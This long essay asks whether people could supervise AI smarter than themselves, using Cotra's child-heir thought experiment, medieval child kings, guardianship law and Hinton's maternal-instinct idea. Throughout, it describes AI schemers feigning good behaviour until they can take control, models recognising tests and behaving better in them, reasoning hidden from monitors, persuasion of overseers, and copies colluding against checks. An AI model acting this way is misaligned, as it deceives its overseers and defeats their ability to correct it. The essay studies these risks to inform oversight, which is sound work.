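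Quantum physics is a strange example of something that a person who knows Newton can't follow. The physicists who created it in the early twentieth century had grown up on Newton, and students now learn the basics in a year or two. Even a physicist who didn't understand the theory could have tested some of its predictions. For example, it predicts the particular colours of light that hot hydrogen gives off, which physicists had measured by the 1880s.

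Failing to understand a design is more worrying when a test would reveal the danger too late. Suppose someone had shown a physicist the design of a simple atomic bomb in 1890, a few years before the discovery of radioactivity. He would have seen a gun that fires one piece of uranium into another, and would have had no reason to object. If he had tested it, he would have learned of the danger only from the explosion.

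Aschenbrenner's main hope is that an AI's good behaviour will carry over from work that people can understand to work that they can't. Developers would reward an AI for honesty on easy questions and rely on it to be honest about the hard ones. As evidence that training can carry over, he notes that human feedback on English answers also improves a model's behaviour in French and Spanish. But French speakers can check the French answers. When nobody can check the AI's work on the hard questions, it is much more difficult to find out whether its honesty has carried over.

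### Is there a single ladder?

The chimpanzee comparison places chimpanzees, humans and AI in ascending order on a single scale of intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think this is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence, and they insist on distinguishing what a system is capable of from how much power it has. This fits the evidence that humans gained their hold over chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge. On this view, AI is another tool with which people can extend their power, as they have with earlier tools.

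Chollet had similarly argued that human intelligence is mostly in our civilisation, with its books, computers and mathematics, and that a clever person raised in the jungle would be only a hairless ape. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, pointed out that in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero played Go against itself for three days and surpassed all the knowledge of the game that generations of human players had built up. He added that the chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who had joined forces online, so the abilities of many minds don't simply add up. If humans owe their power to tools and shared knowledge, an AI might acquire both for itself, and faster.

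That seems right, but Go is an unusually favourable case. Its rules determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from every game without waiting for a person's judgement or the result of an experiment. Most things people want from an AI, such as good medical research or sound legal advice, have no rules that determine whether it has succeeded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on LessWrong, disputes both predictions. Even if they are wrong about both, they could still be right that power comes mainly from tools. In that case, an AI's power depends heavily on which bank accounts, computer networks and laboratories it can use. For now, people decide what an AI can use, at least when their security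 works. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures such as audits, fail-safes, formal verification and giving each system only the access it needs.

### What the makers of AI can do

Chimpanzees didn't build humans, select them or test them. AI developers can compare different versions of a model and discard the ones they don't like. They can put the same model through thousands of invented situations and reset it after each one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made much of these advantages in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). People who raise a child or train an animal can't reach into its brain, whereas a developer's software can read and change every one of the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. In its simplest form, training repeats one small step many times:

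new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L measures how bad the model's answers were, ∇L shows how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and η sets the step size. Each step changes all the weights in the direction that reduces L fastest. No parent or teacher has anything like this power, and this is one of the main reasons Belrose and Pope expect AI to be easier to control than people.

But somebody has to decide which answers are bad. When L comes from human ratings, it includes the raters' mistakes, so the chimpanzee that preferred the visitor with sweets would do no better even with complete control over a human's brain. Access to the weights helps overseers a lot only if they can recognise good work.

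Developers can also look inside a model for signs of dishonesty. Aschenbrenner thinks something like a lie detector may be possible, based on parts of the network that become active when a model lies. But he points out in Situational Awareness that researchers might find several patterns that all seem to represent truth. One might track what the model believes and another what human raters would like to hear. These patterns match whenever the raters would like to hear what the model believes. To tell them apart, researchers need questions that the model knows the answer to and the raters get wrong, but nobody can identify those questions when the subject is hard enough.

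Tests have a different weakness, because a model that behaves well in every test may be trustworthy or may have worked out when it is being tested. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares this problem to Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals were caught doping. An investigation established only years later that he had been doping all along. Karnofsky adds that no test can fully recreate the moment when an AI could actually take control. He also wrote that the AI systems of the time were rarely capable of deceiving their supervisors in the ways he feared, which made the problem hard to study.

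That part of the essay is now out of date. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers found that models often recognise tests, and that some behave better when they do. This can make test results misleading. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in about one test in a thousand, so a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.004%.

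Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by looking inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before answering. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought this would make serious misbehaviour relatively easy to detect, as long as the reasoning stayed in plain English and reflected how the model reached its answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that the written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers still know much more about what goes on in a model than a chimpanzee could know about a human. But if they penalise a model for writing that it suspects a test, it may learn to leave that out.

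## Could a child supervise an adult?

Unlike a chimpanzee, a child can interview people. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a thought experiment around such an interview in "Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning", a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog. She wanted to show why people might train a very capable AI system, approve of everything they see it do, and still end up with one that works against them.

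### The eight-year-old heir

An eight-year-old inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and has no adult she can trust. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her fortune and make the decisions a parent would make, such as where she lives and when she goes to the dentist. She can't see anyone's CV or ring a former employer, so she has to rely on an interview or work trial she designs herself. Many people apply because she is so rich.

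Some of the applicants are saints, who want to manage her estate well and look after her long-term interests. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever makes her happy now or satisfies the letter of her instructions, regardless of the later consequences. The rest are schemers, who want the company's money and power for their own purposes.

Cotra considers three trials. The heir could ask each applicant to explain his plans and hire the one who makes the most sense to her. But she doesn't know which plans are good, so she may pick a sycophant whose appealing plan ruins the company, or a schemer who says whatever gets him the job. She could show the applicants how she would decide things and hire the one who decides most like her, but a company run by an eight-year-old's judgment would probably fail, and a schemer could imitate her decisions. Or she could let several applicants take charge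 for a while and keep the one under whom she was happiest or her bank balance grew fastest. Even if nobody could seize the company during this last trial, as Cotra assumes, a sycophant would do well in it, and so would a schemer who was prepared to wait.

A trial helps only if saints behave differently in it from everyone else. Suppose a share s of the applicants are saints, who pass with probability a, while the others pass with probability b. Among those who pass, the share of saints is

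a·s / (a·s + b·(1 − s))

If a and b are equal, this is s, and the heir has learned nothing. She can also end up worse off. Suppose a fifth of the applicants are saints, but half of the saints fail because they insist on the dentist, while everyone else passes. Saints then make up only a ninth of the remaining applicants.

Cotra's conditions matter a great deal. A former employer knows how an applicant behaved before the applicant had heard of the heir. If a reference check clears every saint and exposes half of the others, the share of saints rises from a fifth to a third, and a second, independent check raises it to a half. A trusted adviser would help even more, and she wouldn't have to be as clever as the applicants, as long as she could read a bank statement and was on the child's side. Real child heirs have usually had a guardian or regent. The size of the prize matters too, because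 hardly anyone would behave perfectly for a year to steal something of little value.

The heir's age matters less than it seems. A forty-year-old businesswoman hiring under the same conditions would recognise bad plans and so reject many of the sycophants. But she would have no reason to object to a schemer who ran the company well until he controlled it. Employers of ordinary intelligence do hire embezzlers, who need not be cleverer than their employers.

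In Cotra's analogy, the heir stands for the people who train a model, and hiring stands for training, which searches through models for one that performs well. A sycophantic model that gives financial advice might put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. Her example of a schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always helps it, so it develops the aim of gaining that knowledge for its own sake. Later it works out that people are training it and would change this aim if they noticed it, so it behaves as they would like until they can no longer stop it.

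How much this should worry us depends on how common saints are among the models training could produce. According to Cotra, optimists tend to expect honesty to carry over to answers people can't check, as Aschenbrenner later hoped, while pessimists think training will produce schemers more easily than saints. Optimists also suggest rewarding models for exposing one another, as the heir could offer a bonus to any applicant who caught another cheating. Pessimists reply that if most applicants are schemers, they would gain more by working together against her.

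### From high school back to first grade

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner compares people overseeing the first somewhat superhuman systems to a smart high schooler supervising a PhD graduate. With true superintelligence, the overseer is more like a first grader, aged six or seven. Elsewhere in the chapter, he describes first graders having to supervise people with several doctorates each.

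The high schooler and the first grader represent human overseers at two stages of the same forecast. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. In that time, the overseers would go from being like high schoolers to being like first graders relative to the AI. A real child takes about eight years to get from first grade to high school.

A bright high schooler could do a fair amount. She could check the graduate's arithmetic, look up whether the papers he cites exist, and notice when today's explanation contradicts yesterday's. Aschenbrenner expects supervisors to gain something because judging work is usually easier than doing it. A paper that took him months or years to write would take someone a couple of hours to assess, though fraud might take longer to find. But he also notes that GPT-3 could not have reliably caught a misbehaving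 GPT-4. By the time he wrote, pay for human raters had risen within a few years from a few dollars to about $100 an hour for the hardest questions.

A first grader could do almost none of the high schooler's checks. If the gap widens as fast as Aschenbrenner fears, developers may have only months to notice that a method has stopped working and find another. If it widens over decades, they could replace their methods as they went, and the comparison to a first grader would be much less useful.

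Geoffrey Hinton used an even younger child in his comparison. Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, recalls him telling a conference in Las Vegas that superintelligent AI could handle people as an adult handles a three-year-old, by giving them the digital equivalent of sweets. The child may understand that the adult wants her to put her coat on, and she does it because he will reward her with a sweet. She could therefore judge the adult correctly, which Cotra's heir has trouble doing, and still do what he wants.

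### When children stop believing a liar

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Vikram Jaswal and three students describe a hiding game they played with three-year-olds. An adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told the child it was under the other. The child then searched under one cup and kept the sticker if it was there. Each child played eight times. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told* reports that nine of the 16 children never found a sticker. A child who chose by tossing a coin would have had a 1 in 256 chance of never finding one. As overseers, these nine did worse than chance because they believed the adult's lie every time.

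Other children saw the adult silently place an arrow on the wrong cup, and soon learned to search under the other one. Jaswal and his students concluded that three-year-olds are especially inclined to believe what people say. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* suggests that the children who saw the arrow may instead have kept trusting the adult and decided that her arrow meant something else.

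Warnings don't seem to help much at this age. In *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014), experimenters told children playing a similar game that their opponent was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they lost. The children saw where the sticker was after each of ten rounds, but the youngest still didn't learn to choose the bowl the opponent hadn't pointed to. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard her say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds looked where she said it was, while four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen her put it. Mascaro and Morin mention other experiments in which three-year-olds rejected a claim that contradicted what they had seen, so the result depends on the details of the experiment.

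A child may also go along with an adult she doesn't believe. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim and found it was false, but between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the experimenter, still endorsed it. If the heir is too polite to say that an applicant is wrong, her approval will mislead even when her judgment is sound.

Three-year-olds do better when they can compare two people. In *Trust in Testimony*, three- and four-year-olds heard one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Children who consistently identified the unreliable speaker went on to learn new words from the reliable one. But familiarity can also affect whom children trust. In *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), 61 children aged three to five heard conflicting information from a teacher they knew and one they didn't. At first, all three age groups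 preferred the familiar teacher. The children then watched one teacher name ordinary objects correctly and the other name them wrongly. The older children took account of the mistakes, but the three-year-olds' preference hardly changed, which suggests that a three-year-old heir would probably hire an applicant she already knew.

*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) argues that vigilance consists of several abilities that develop separately. By three, children prefer to believe a kind person over a mean one. At four, they understand that what a known liar tells them is false. At around four, they also begin to recognise a lie from knowing that the speaker intends to deceive them, and they get better at this until about six.

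Children improve gradually overall, but they can improve quite sharply on a particular task. These experiments compared children of different ages instead of following the same children over time, so they can't show whether each child improves slowly or suddenly. If children abruptly stopped trusting liars, but at different ages, their average score would still rise smoothly with age.

A child's behavior can change sharply without the child acquiring a new ability. *Epistemology for Beginners* (Mascaro and Morin, 2015) reports six studies with 140 children aged two to five. Three-year-olds could already treat a statement as false when the experimenter told them it wasn't true. Mascaro and Morin suggest that these children understand falsehood but rarely suspect it, because they expect people to tell the truth. That expectation makes sense for someone who depends on a few caregivers for nearly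 everything. If Mascaro and Morin are right, an overseer could have the ability she needs and still fail because she trusts too readily.

### A stranger with a gift

The closest experiment to the heir's problem took place in a Chinese kindergarten. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (Mou, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a stranger came into a room where a child was playing alone and joined in. The stranger said they knew the child's parents, gave either the right names or the wrong ones, and then invited the child out to a car to collect a gift. Each group had about 15 children.

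| Share of children who went | Aged 3–4, right names | Aged 3–4, wrong names | Aged 5–6, right names | Aged 5–6, wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a woman | 69% | 57% | 47% | 7% |
| With a man | 47% | 73% | 27% | 7% |

The younger children often went with the stranger, whatever she said. Most of the older ones seem to have noticed when the names were wrong, but nearly half of them went with a woman who had the names right. A kidnapper can learn the names of a child's parents. Similarly, a schemer who knows how the heir will test him can prepare, so her tests will mostly catch careless schemers.

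A simple rule seems to have protected the children better than their judgment of the stranger. All the children who refused to go with the man had learned not to leave with strangers, compared with six of the 23 who went. Older children were probably more likely to have learned the rule, so age may explain part of the difference. Still, a child can follow such a rule without working out what anyone wants. The heir might likewise make a rule that nobody may sell the company before she turns 18.

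At eight, she would also be much less gullible than the three-year-olds. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged three, five, seven and nine played a trust game, and the three-year-olds trusted their partners most. PsyPost describes a game in which one player points to one of two boxes and keeps a sweet if the other player looks in the wrong one. Children over seven played it as adults do, mostly lying but sometimes telling the truth so that their opponent couldn't just pick the other box. After that, the changes seem gradual. Wheeler, Bayliss and Ohan (2025), in *Age-related differences in trust beliefs during middle childhood*, found only small declines in trust as children got older.

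An eight-year-old therefore knows that some of the applicants will lie to her, but she struggles to work out which ones. Mascaro and Morin note in *Gullible's travel* that adults, including experts, also do badly when they have only a speaker's behaviour to go on, even with people they know well. Adults often catch liars by checking records or asking somebody else, which Cotra's heir cannot do.

### How the heir's position differs from ours

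A child has important advantages over a chimpanzee. She can ask an applicant why he wants to sell the factory, put the same question to his rivals in separate rooms and compare the answers. She can write down what he promised and check it a year later. She will also grow up, so she could offer short contracts and postpone the biggest decisions until she understands them. That plan works only if she keeps the power to dismiss people in the meantime, and in Cotra's story she gives up that power when she hires a chief executive.

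People overseeing AI can also ask questions, keep records and learn, but Aschenbrenner forecasts that AI will improve much faster than they do. So they may gain less by waiting than the heir would, unless they can slow AI down or get help they trust.

The heir's applicants are also easier to understand than an AI might be. They were once children, and even the schemers want things like money and power, which an eight-year-old can grasp. If she finds one of them copying the key to the safe, she can guess what he wants. Cotra compares AI models to alien employees, whose motives may be very strange. For example, nobody would naturally suspect that a model that designs drugs wants to build particle colliders.

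An adult applicant also has a past, even if Cotra doesn't let the heir look into it. Neighbours and old colleagues saw how he behaved when he had nothing to gain from impressing the heir. A new AI model has little history apart from the training and tests that its developers set up.

### Can adults resist a more persuasive AI?

The heir's first trial, in which she hires whoever explains his plans best, is the one most vulnerable to a persuasive candidate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well adults resist persuasion. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. Together with a further experiment on charitable giving, the study included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

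Ordinary members of the public shifted people's ratings by 4.7 points more than a chat about something unrelated to politics did. For elite debaters, four of them world champions, the figure was 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they had a chance of winning £1,000. The AI models beat them by 4.6 points, which is more than the debaters' lead over ordinary people. The debaters were still about four points behind after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. In the charity experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional fundraisers persuaded them to give an extra 7p.

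The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This is much like the three-year-olds and their stickers, except that those children saw after every round that they had been wrong, whereas nobody showed the adults which claims were false. Unlike an auditor, the adults also had no particular reason to check. About half of those who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to the AI. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

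The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters the researchers had coached. An overseer could impose the same limits on any AI that has to justify its work to her, and take as long as she liked to check each claim. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, who can shift people's views by nearly ten points in 15 minutes.

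## What happened when children held authority over adults?

The heir in Cotra's thought experiment has to choose her own guardian without help. When real children inherited kingdoms or fortunes, other adults usually chose the guardian, and how the child fared depended a great deal on whether anyone monitored the guardian afterwards.

### Who ruled for a child king

Between 500 and 1500, nearly 100 emperors, kings and queens in Europe and Byzantium came to the throne before the age of 15, according to History Today's *Minor Monarchs*. Emily Joan Ward's *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050* (2017) compares seven of these rulers, who became kings between 1056 and 1249.

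Each boy became king at once and charters went out in his name, but an adult guardian, or regent, usually governed for him. No law determined who became regent. A dying king could nominate someone, but the leading nobles and churchmen had to accept his choice. When Louis VIII of France left his widow, Blanche of Castile, in charge in 1226, the men at his deathbed had to confirm the decision. Ward found that the nobles who became guardians had always been prominent at the previous king's court, so people knew how they had behaved while serving an adult king. Cotra's heir cannot get this kind of reference for the adults around him.

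People distrusted uncles as guardians for a boy. A Norman law book of about 1200 warned that a child's blood relatives would want him dead so that they could inherit. Among Ward's seven kings, only Philip I of France had an uncle as guardian, Count Baldwin of Flanders, who was his uncle by marriage. Philip's father also had a living brother, but that brother had once tried to seize the throne.

Some statistical evidence supports this distrust. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1799 and found that male relatives mainly protected a monarch from being deposed by outsiders, while female relatives also reduced the risk of being deposed by family. This makes mothers look like the safest guardians, but of the seven boys' mothers, only Blanche stayed in charge until her son grew up.

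The people watching the regent were mostly other nobles, some of whom wanted to be regent themselves. In 1062 Archbishop Anno of Cologne lured the eleven-year-old Henry IV of Germany onto a boat on the Rhine and carried him off, ending his mother's regency. Henry jumped overboard, and a count had to pull him out. Ward points out that kidnapping a boy king acknowledged him as king, since anyone who wanted to govern needed him. Nobles could remove a regent they disliked and leave the child on the throne. But Anno was hardly acting for Henry's benefit, and Henry had no say in what happened.

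Ward (2022) argues in *Royal Childhood and Child Kingship* that a boy king's participation and assent could matter in daily rule. But a boy who assents to a charter is poorly placed to judge whether the regent is governing well.

### How often child kings lost their thrones

None of Ward's seven kings lost his throne as a child. She thinks only two, Malcolm IV of Scotland and Henry III of England, faced a serious attempt to replace them, and in both cases the trouble began in the previous reign. But seven is a small sample. Even if every child king had a 35% chance of losing his throne, there would be about a 5% chance that all seven kept theirs.

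The seven are also all boys who became king, so this count leaves out children who had a claim to the throne but never became king. When Richard I of England died in 1199, his twelve-year-old nephew Arthur of Brittany had a good claim to succeed him. Arthur's uncle John took the crown instead, captured Arthur three years later and probably had him killed.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) is a much larger study, covering 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It compares three rules of succession. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits, under election the nobles choose the monarch, and under agnatic seniority the king's next brother inherits.

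| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Average age on taking the throne | Share deposed by their own subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 26 | 16% |
| Election | 386 | 30 | 49% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 35 | 57% |

These figures include child monarchs, but Kokkonen and Sundell do not give a separate rate for them. Ward does not either, and neither study reports how often regents refused to hand over power. In England, six boys under 15 became king after the Norman Conquest, and only Edward V lost the crown while still a child. Richard II and Henry VI lost theirs as adults. Edward III became king at 14, but Roger Mortimer ruled in his name, with the help of Edward's mother, until Edward seized power at 17. Being king was dangerous at any age. According to the University of Cambridge, the criminologist Manuel Eisner found that murder accounted for 15% of the deaths of 1,513 European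 monarchs between 600 and 1800.

Primogeniture, the rule most likely to put a child on the throne, was also the safest for monarchs. Kokkonen and Sundell give two reasons. Everyone knew who would be next, so the nobles could rally round him. And a son could wait for his father to die, while a brother of about the same age might never get his turn. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those succeeded by sons. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* adds that states with primogeniture had fewer civil wars when a monarch died.

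Kokkonen and Sundell also found that a monarch's risk of being deposed was about 2% higher for each year older he was when he took the throne. By that estimate, a king crowned at ten was about a third less likely to be deposed in any given year than one crowned at 30. They suggest that nobles stayed loyal to a young monarch because he might be around to reward them for decades. However, the effect was not statistically significant when they used another historian's list of depositions. Their model also assumes that every year of age makes the same difference, so it could miss a danger that applies only to small children.

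A boy king could keep his crown even when his nobles served him badly. In nearly all of Ward's cases, nobles turned to violence within a year or two of the boy's accession, often to seize disputed land or church property. She argues that nobles did much the same at the start of an adult's reign, but admits that she can't tell whether the violence was worse under a child.

### Henry III and Edward V

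Henry III was nine when his father, King John, died in October 1216. Rebel barons held London and had invited the French king's son to take the throne. Henry's supporters chose William Marshal as regent, who was about 70 and had served the royal family for most of his life. Marshal won the war within a year and let the rebel nobles keep their lands, which gave them a reason to stop fighting.

When the keeper of Newark castle refused to give it up in 1218, Marshal took the young king, Henry, along to the siege, because it was harder to defy the king in person. But Henry did not command much respect otherwise. Pandulf, the Pope's representative in England, complained that the men of Tickhill castle called Henry a boy and not a king.

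Henry's council also limited the regent's power by ruling that nobody could make a permanent grant in the king's name until Henry came of age. This stopped a regent from permanently giving royal estates to his friends. When Marshal was dying in 1219, he entrusted the boy to Pandulf and did not try to pass the regency to his own son. In 1227 Henry, now 19, announced that he would make permanent grants himself. Hubert de Burgh, the most powerful man in the government since Marshal's death, had grown rich and stayed on as chief minister. In 1232 Henry dismissed him, imprisoned him and demanded an account of the money he had handled.

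Edward V was twelve when his father, Edward IV, died in April 1483. His uncle Richard, Duke of Gloucester, met him on the road to London and arrested the two maternal relatives who were looking after him. The royal council then made Gloucester Protector. In June Gloucester had Lord Hastings, a councillor loyal to the boy, beheaded without trial, and took custody of Edward's nine-year-old brother. Gloucester's supporters declared both boys illegitimate, and by the end of the month he was King Richard III. Nobody saw the boys after that summer.

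Gloucester fit the Norman law book's warning about guardians, since only a few children were ahead of him in line for the throne. He also controlled Edward, and he removed one at a time the people who could have stopped him, before they had agreed to act together.

Edward's age may have increased the danger. He would probably have taken power within a few years, and he had grown up among his mother's family, whom Gloucester had just attacked, so Gloucester had reason to fear what he would do as an adult king. Suppose a guardian would gain G by cheating but would lose L if the ward later held him to account, and the probability of that is p. He should expect to gain from cheating only if G is greater than p × L. If he could steal £1,000 but would lose £5,000 if caught, he should be honest as long as p is above 20%. But a guardian who can make sure that the ward never grows up can bring p close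 to zero. The prospect of being held to account deters an honest guardian from cheating, but it may drive one who has already done something unforgivable to do something worse.

### Guardians of children's property

Children who inherit land or money face the same problem on a smaller scale, and the law has addressed it for centuries. In England, the Statute of Marlborough of 1267 barred guardians from selling or ruining an heir's land if it carried no duty of military service, and required them to account for its income when the heir came of age. The common law gave guardianship of these heirs to the nearest relative who could not inherit the land. If the land came from the child's father, for example, the mother's brother could look after it, because he would gain nothing from the child's death.

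Modern law adds more checks. In many American states, a court appoints a guardian to manage a child's property. The guardian has to file a list of what the child owns and then regular accounts, usually every year. The guardian often has to post a bond too, normally an insurer's promise to repay what the guardian steals or loses through misconduct. The insurer investigates the guardian before agreeing, because its own money is at risk. When the child turns 18, the guardian files a final account, which the former ward can challenge in court.

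The bond matters because a right to sue is of little use if the money is gone. Jackie Coogan, who starred with Charlie Chaplin in *The Kid* (1921), earned several million dollars as a child. His mother and stepfather spent most of it, and when he sued them as an adult he recovered only about $126,000. California law at the time gave a child's earnings to the parents, so no court had reviewed the accounts while he was young. The state responded in 1939 with a law that let courts set aside part of a child actor's pay.

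Guardians and trustees also owe a duty of loyalty, meaning they must not profit from their position without permission. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The judge made him hand it over, although the court did not find that he had acted dishonestly. One reason for such a strict rule is that a child can't tell whether a trustee tried hard to persuade the landlord, and a judge may not be able to either, but it is much easier to find out whose name is on the lease.

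All this depends on a court that has no stake in the outcome. Heirs to English land that did carry a duty of military service were worse off. If the father held land directly from the Crown and died while the heir was under age, the Crown took over the wardship. It could keep the income from that land and sell the right to arrange the child's marriage. Henry VIII set up the Court of Wards in 1540 to manage these wardships. The court had rules against ruining a ward's land, but it also raised money by selling wardships, sometimes to the child's own mother and sometimes to strangers.

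The court's officials profited too, including William Cecil, Lord Burghley, who ran it for most of Elizabeth I's reign. The historian Joel Hurstfield studied a list of payments for eleven wardships from near the end of Burghley's life and found that Burghley had privately received more than three times as much as the Crown. Even after coming of age, an heir had to pay the Crown to get his land back.

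The judges and officials of this court were as capable as any guardian, but they had little reason to be strict with buyers who were paying them. The wards' families had to deal with the court themselves. Parliament, which was full of landowners, abolished the court in 1646. When the monarchy returned in 1660, Charles II agreed to give up the income in exchange for a tax on drink.

### What would do the same job for AI

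None of these children could judge their guardians, but many fared reasonably well anyway. Adults as able as the guardians checked their work on the children's behalf, and the guardians knew that the children would one day have the power to reward or punish them.

For AI, the first protection would mean having systems of similar ability check one another's work, or giving human experts good enough tools to do it. The checkers would also need reasons of their own to object. An insurer loses money if the guardian it covers steals, and a regent's rivals may get his job if he falls. Suppose a regent can seize the throne only if four councillors all keep quiet, and each has a 50% chance of keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the regent has about a 6% chance of getting away with it. If they all follow the same leader, his chance is 50%. Four copies of one AI model might behave more like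 councillors who follow the same leader.

With an AI, the second protection would be that people could eventually understand what it had done, perhaps through better tools or further research. They would need records that the AI could not alter, and it would help to keep its important decisions reversible until then, as Henry III's council did with royal grants. The AI would also have to care about being judged later. Marshal had lands, a reputation and children to think of, but a model that its developers plan to replace in six months may have nothing to lose by the time anyone works out what it did.

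Cotra's scenario excludes both protections, because the heir has no adult she can trust and gives up control years before she can judge how the company is run. A real eight-year-old could own the same company fairly safely with an honest court and a bonded guardian.

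## Do babies or animals ever control more intelligent beings?

The boy kings and young heirs depended on capable adults to check their guardians. A baby can't check anyone or threaten to hold them to account later, yet it gets a tired adult out of bed several times a night. Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI developers should copy this relationship. In August 2025 he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). When he repeated the claim to Zhao (2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*), he added that he meant large differences in intelligence, so a politician with cleverer advisers doesn't count. He was still making the comparison in October 2026, at a science festival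 in Tenerife (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

### How a baby gets its way

Hinton told Zhao that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and that she cares about it. He credits evolution with all three, and he doesn't claim that the baby supervises her. The baby's influence therefore comes from its mother's drives, and the baby doesn't need to know what she is doing or whether she does it well.

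A mother can't reliably tell from a cry alone what her baby wants. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues (2023) recorded about 39,000 cries from 24 babies and found that neither people nor a machine-learning program could reliably identify from the sound why a baby was crying. The mother has to work out the reason herself and judge whether her remedy was a good one. In nineteenth-century England, many parents and nurses quietened babies with Godfrey's Cordial, a syrup that contained opium, and some of the babies died.

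Evolution hasn't made mothers obey their babies, either. The biologist Robert Trivers explained why in 1974. Suppose another month of milk would raise a baby's chance of survival by B but lower a future sibling's by C. The mother is equally related to both children, so natural selection favours mothers who keep nursing only if B is greater than C. The baby shares half its genes with a full sibling, so selection favours babies who demand milk as long as B is greater than C/2. If B is 6 percentage points and C is 10, selection favours a baby who keeps crying for milk and a mother who refuses.

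Hinton told Zhao that mothers want the best for their children even when a child has a disability. Many do, but the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy documented in *Mother Nature* (1999) that mothers in many societies have abandoned or killed newborns, often when they were poor or had no help. Mammals cared for their young long before humans existed, yet the drive to do so still depends on circumstances.

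### Building the drive into a machine

Hinton wants developers to make AI care more about people than about itself. He expects such an AI to keep caring even if it could rewrite its own code. He compares this to a mother who might like to sleep through her baby's crying. He thinks most mothers would still refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off, because they know the baby would suffer.

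This is a reasonable argument, since anyone deciding whether to change their aims will judge the change by the aims they already have. But it applies just as well to aims that came out slightly wrong. A mother who is convinced that her son should never leave home won't want anyone to change her mind. If developers gave an AI a faulty version of maternal care, it might protect us but firmly resist any attempt to correct the fault.

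Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build the drive. Egan reported in 2025 that the technical method wasn't clear to Hinton. Egan's *Godfather of AI* quotes him a year later, at the same conference, still saying "we have to figure out how". BetaKit reports that he told an audience in Toronto that the proposal was "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no established way to ensure that a superintelligent system would consistently put human safety first.

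Evolution also had an advantage that developers lack, because mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants, however devoted they looked. Developers mostly have to judge a model by how it behaves in training and tests, and Hinton himself warned in Tenerife that an AI might cheat on these, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. They have to tell a model that cares from one that acts as if it cares, just as Cotra's heir has to tell saints from schemers. Hinton's plan therefore can't fully replace oversight, which has to work at least while people are building the AI. He seems to accept this, since he told reporters in 2026 that we might succeed "because we're still in control".

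Some of the AI mothers might turn out badly, and Hinton expects the others to restrain them. But the mothers may all fail together if developers train them in the same way.

### Li, LeCun and Thagard

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, told CNN the day after Hinton's 2025 talk that his idea was "the wrong way to frame it". She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly. A well-loved baby has no say in where it lives, and an AI that cared about us might overrule us for our own good. According to one of Hinton's slides in Toronto, the AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", which would leave the AI to decide what that potential is.

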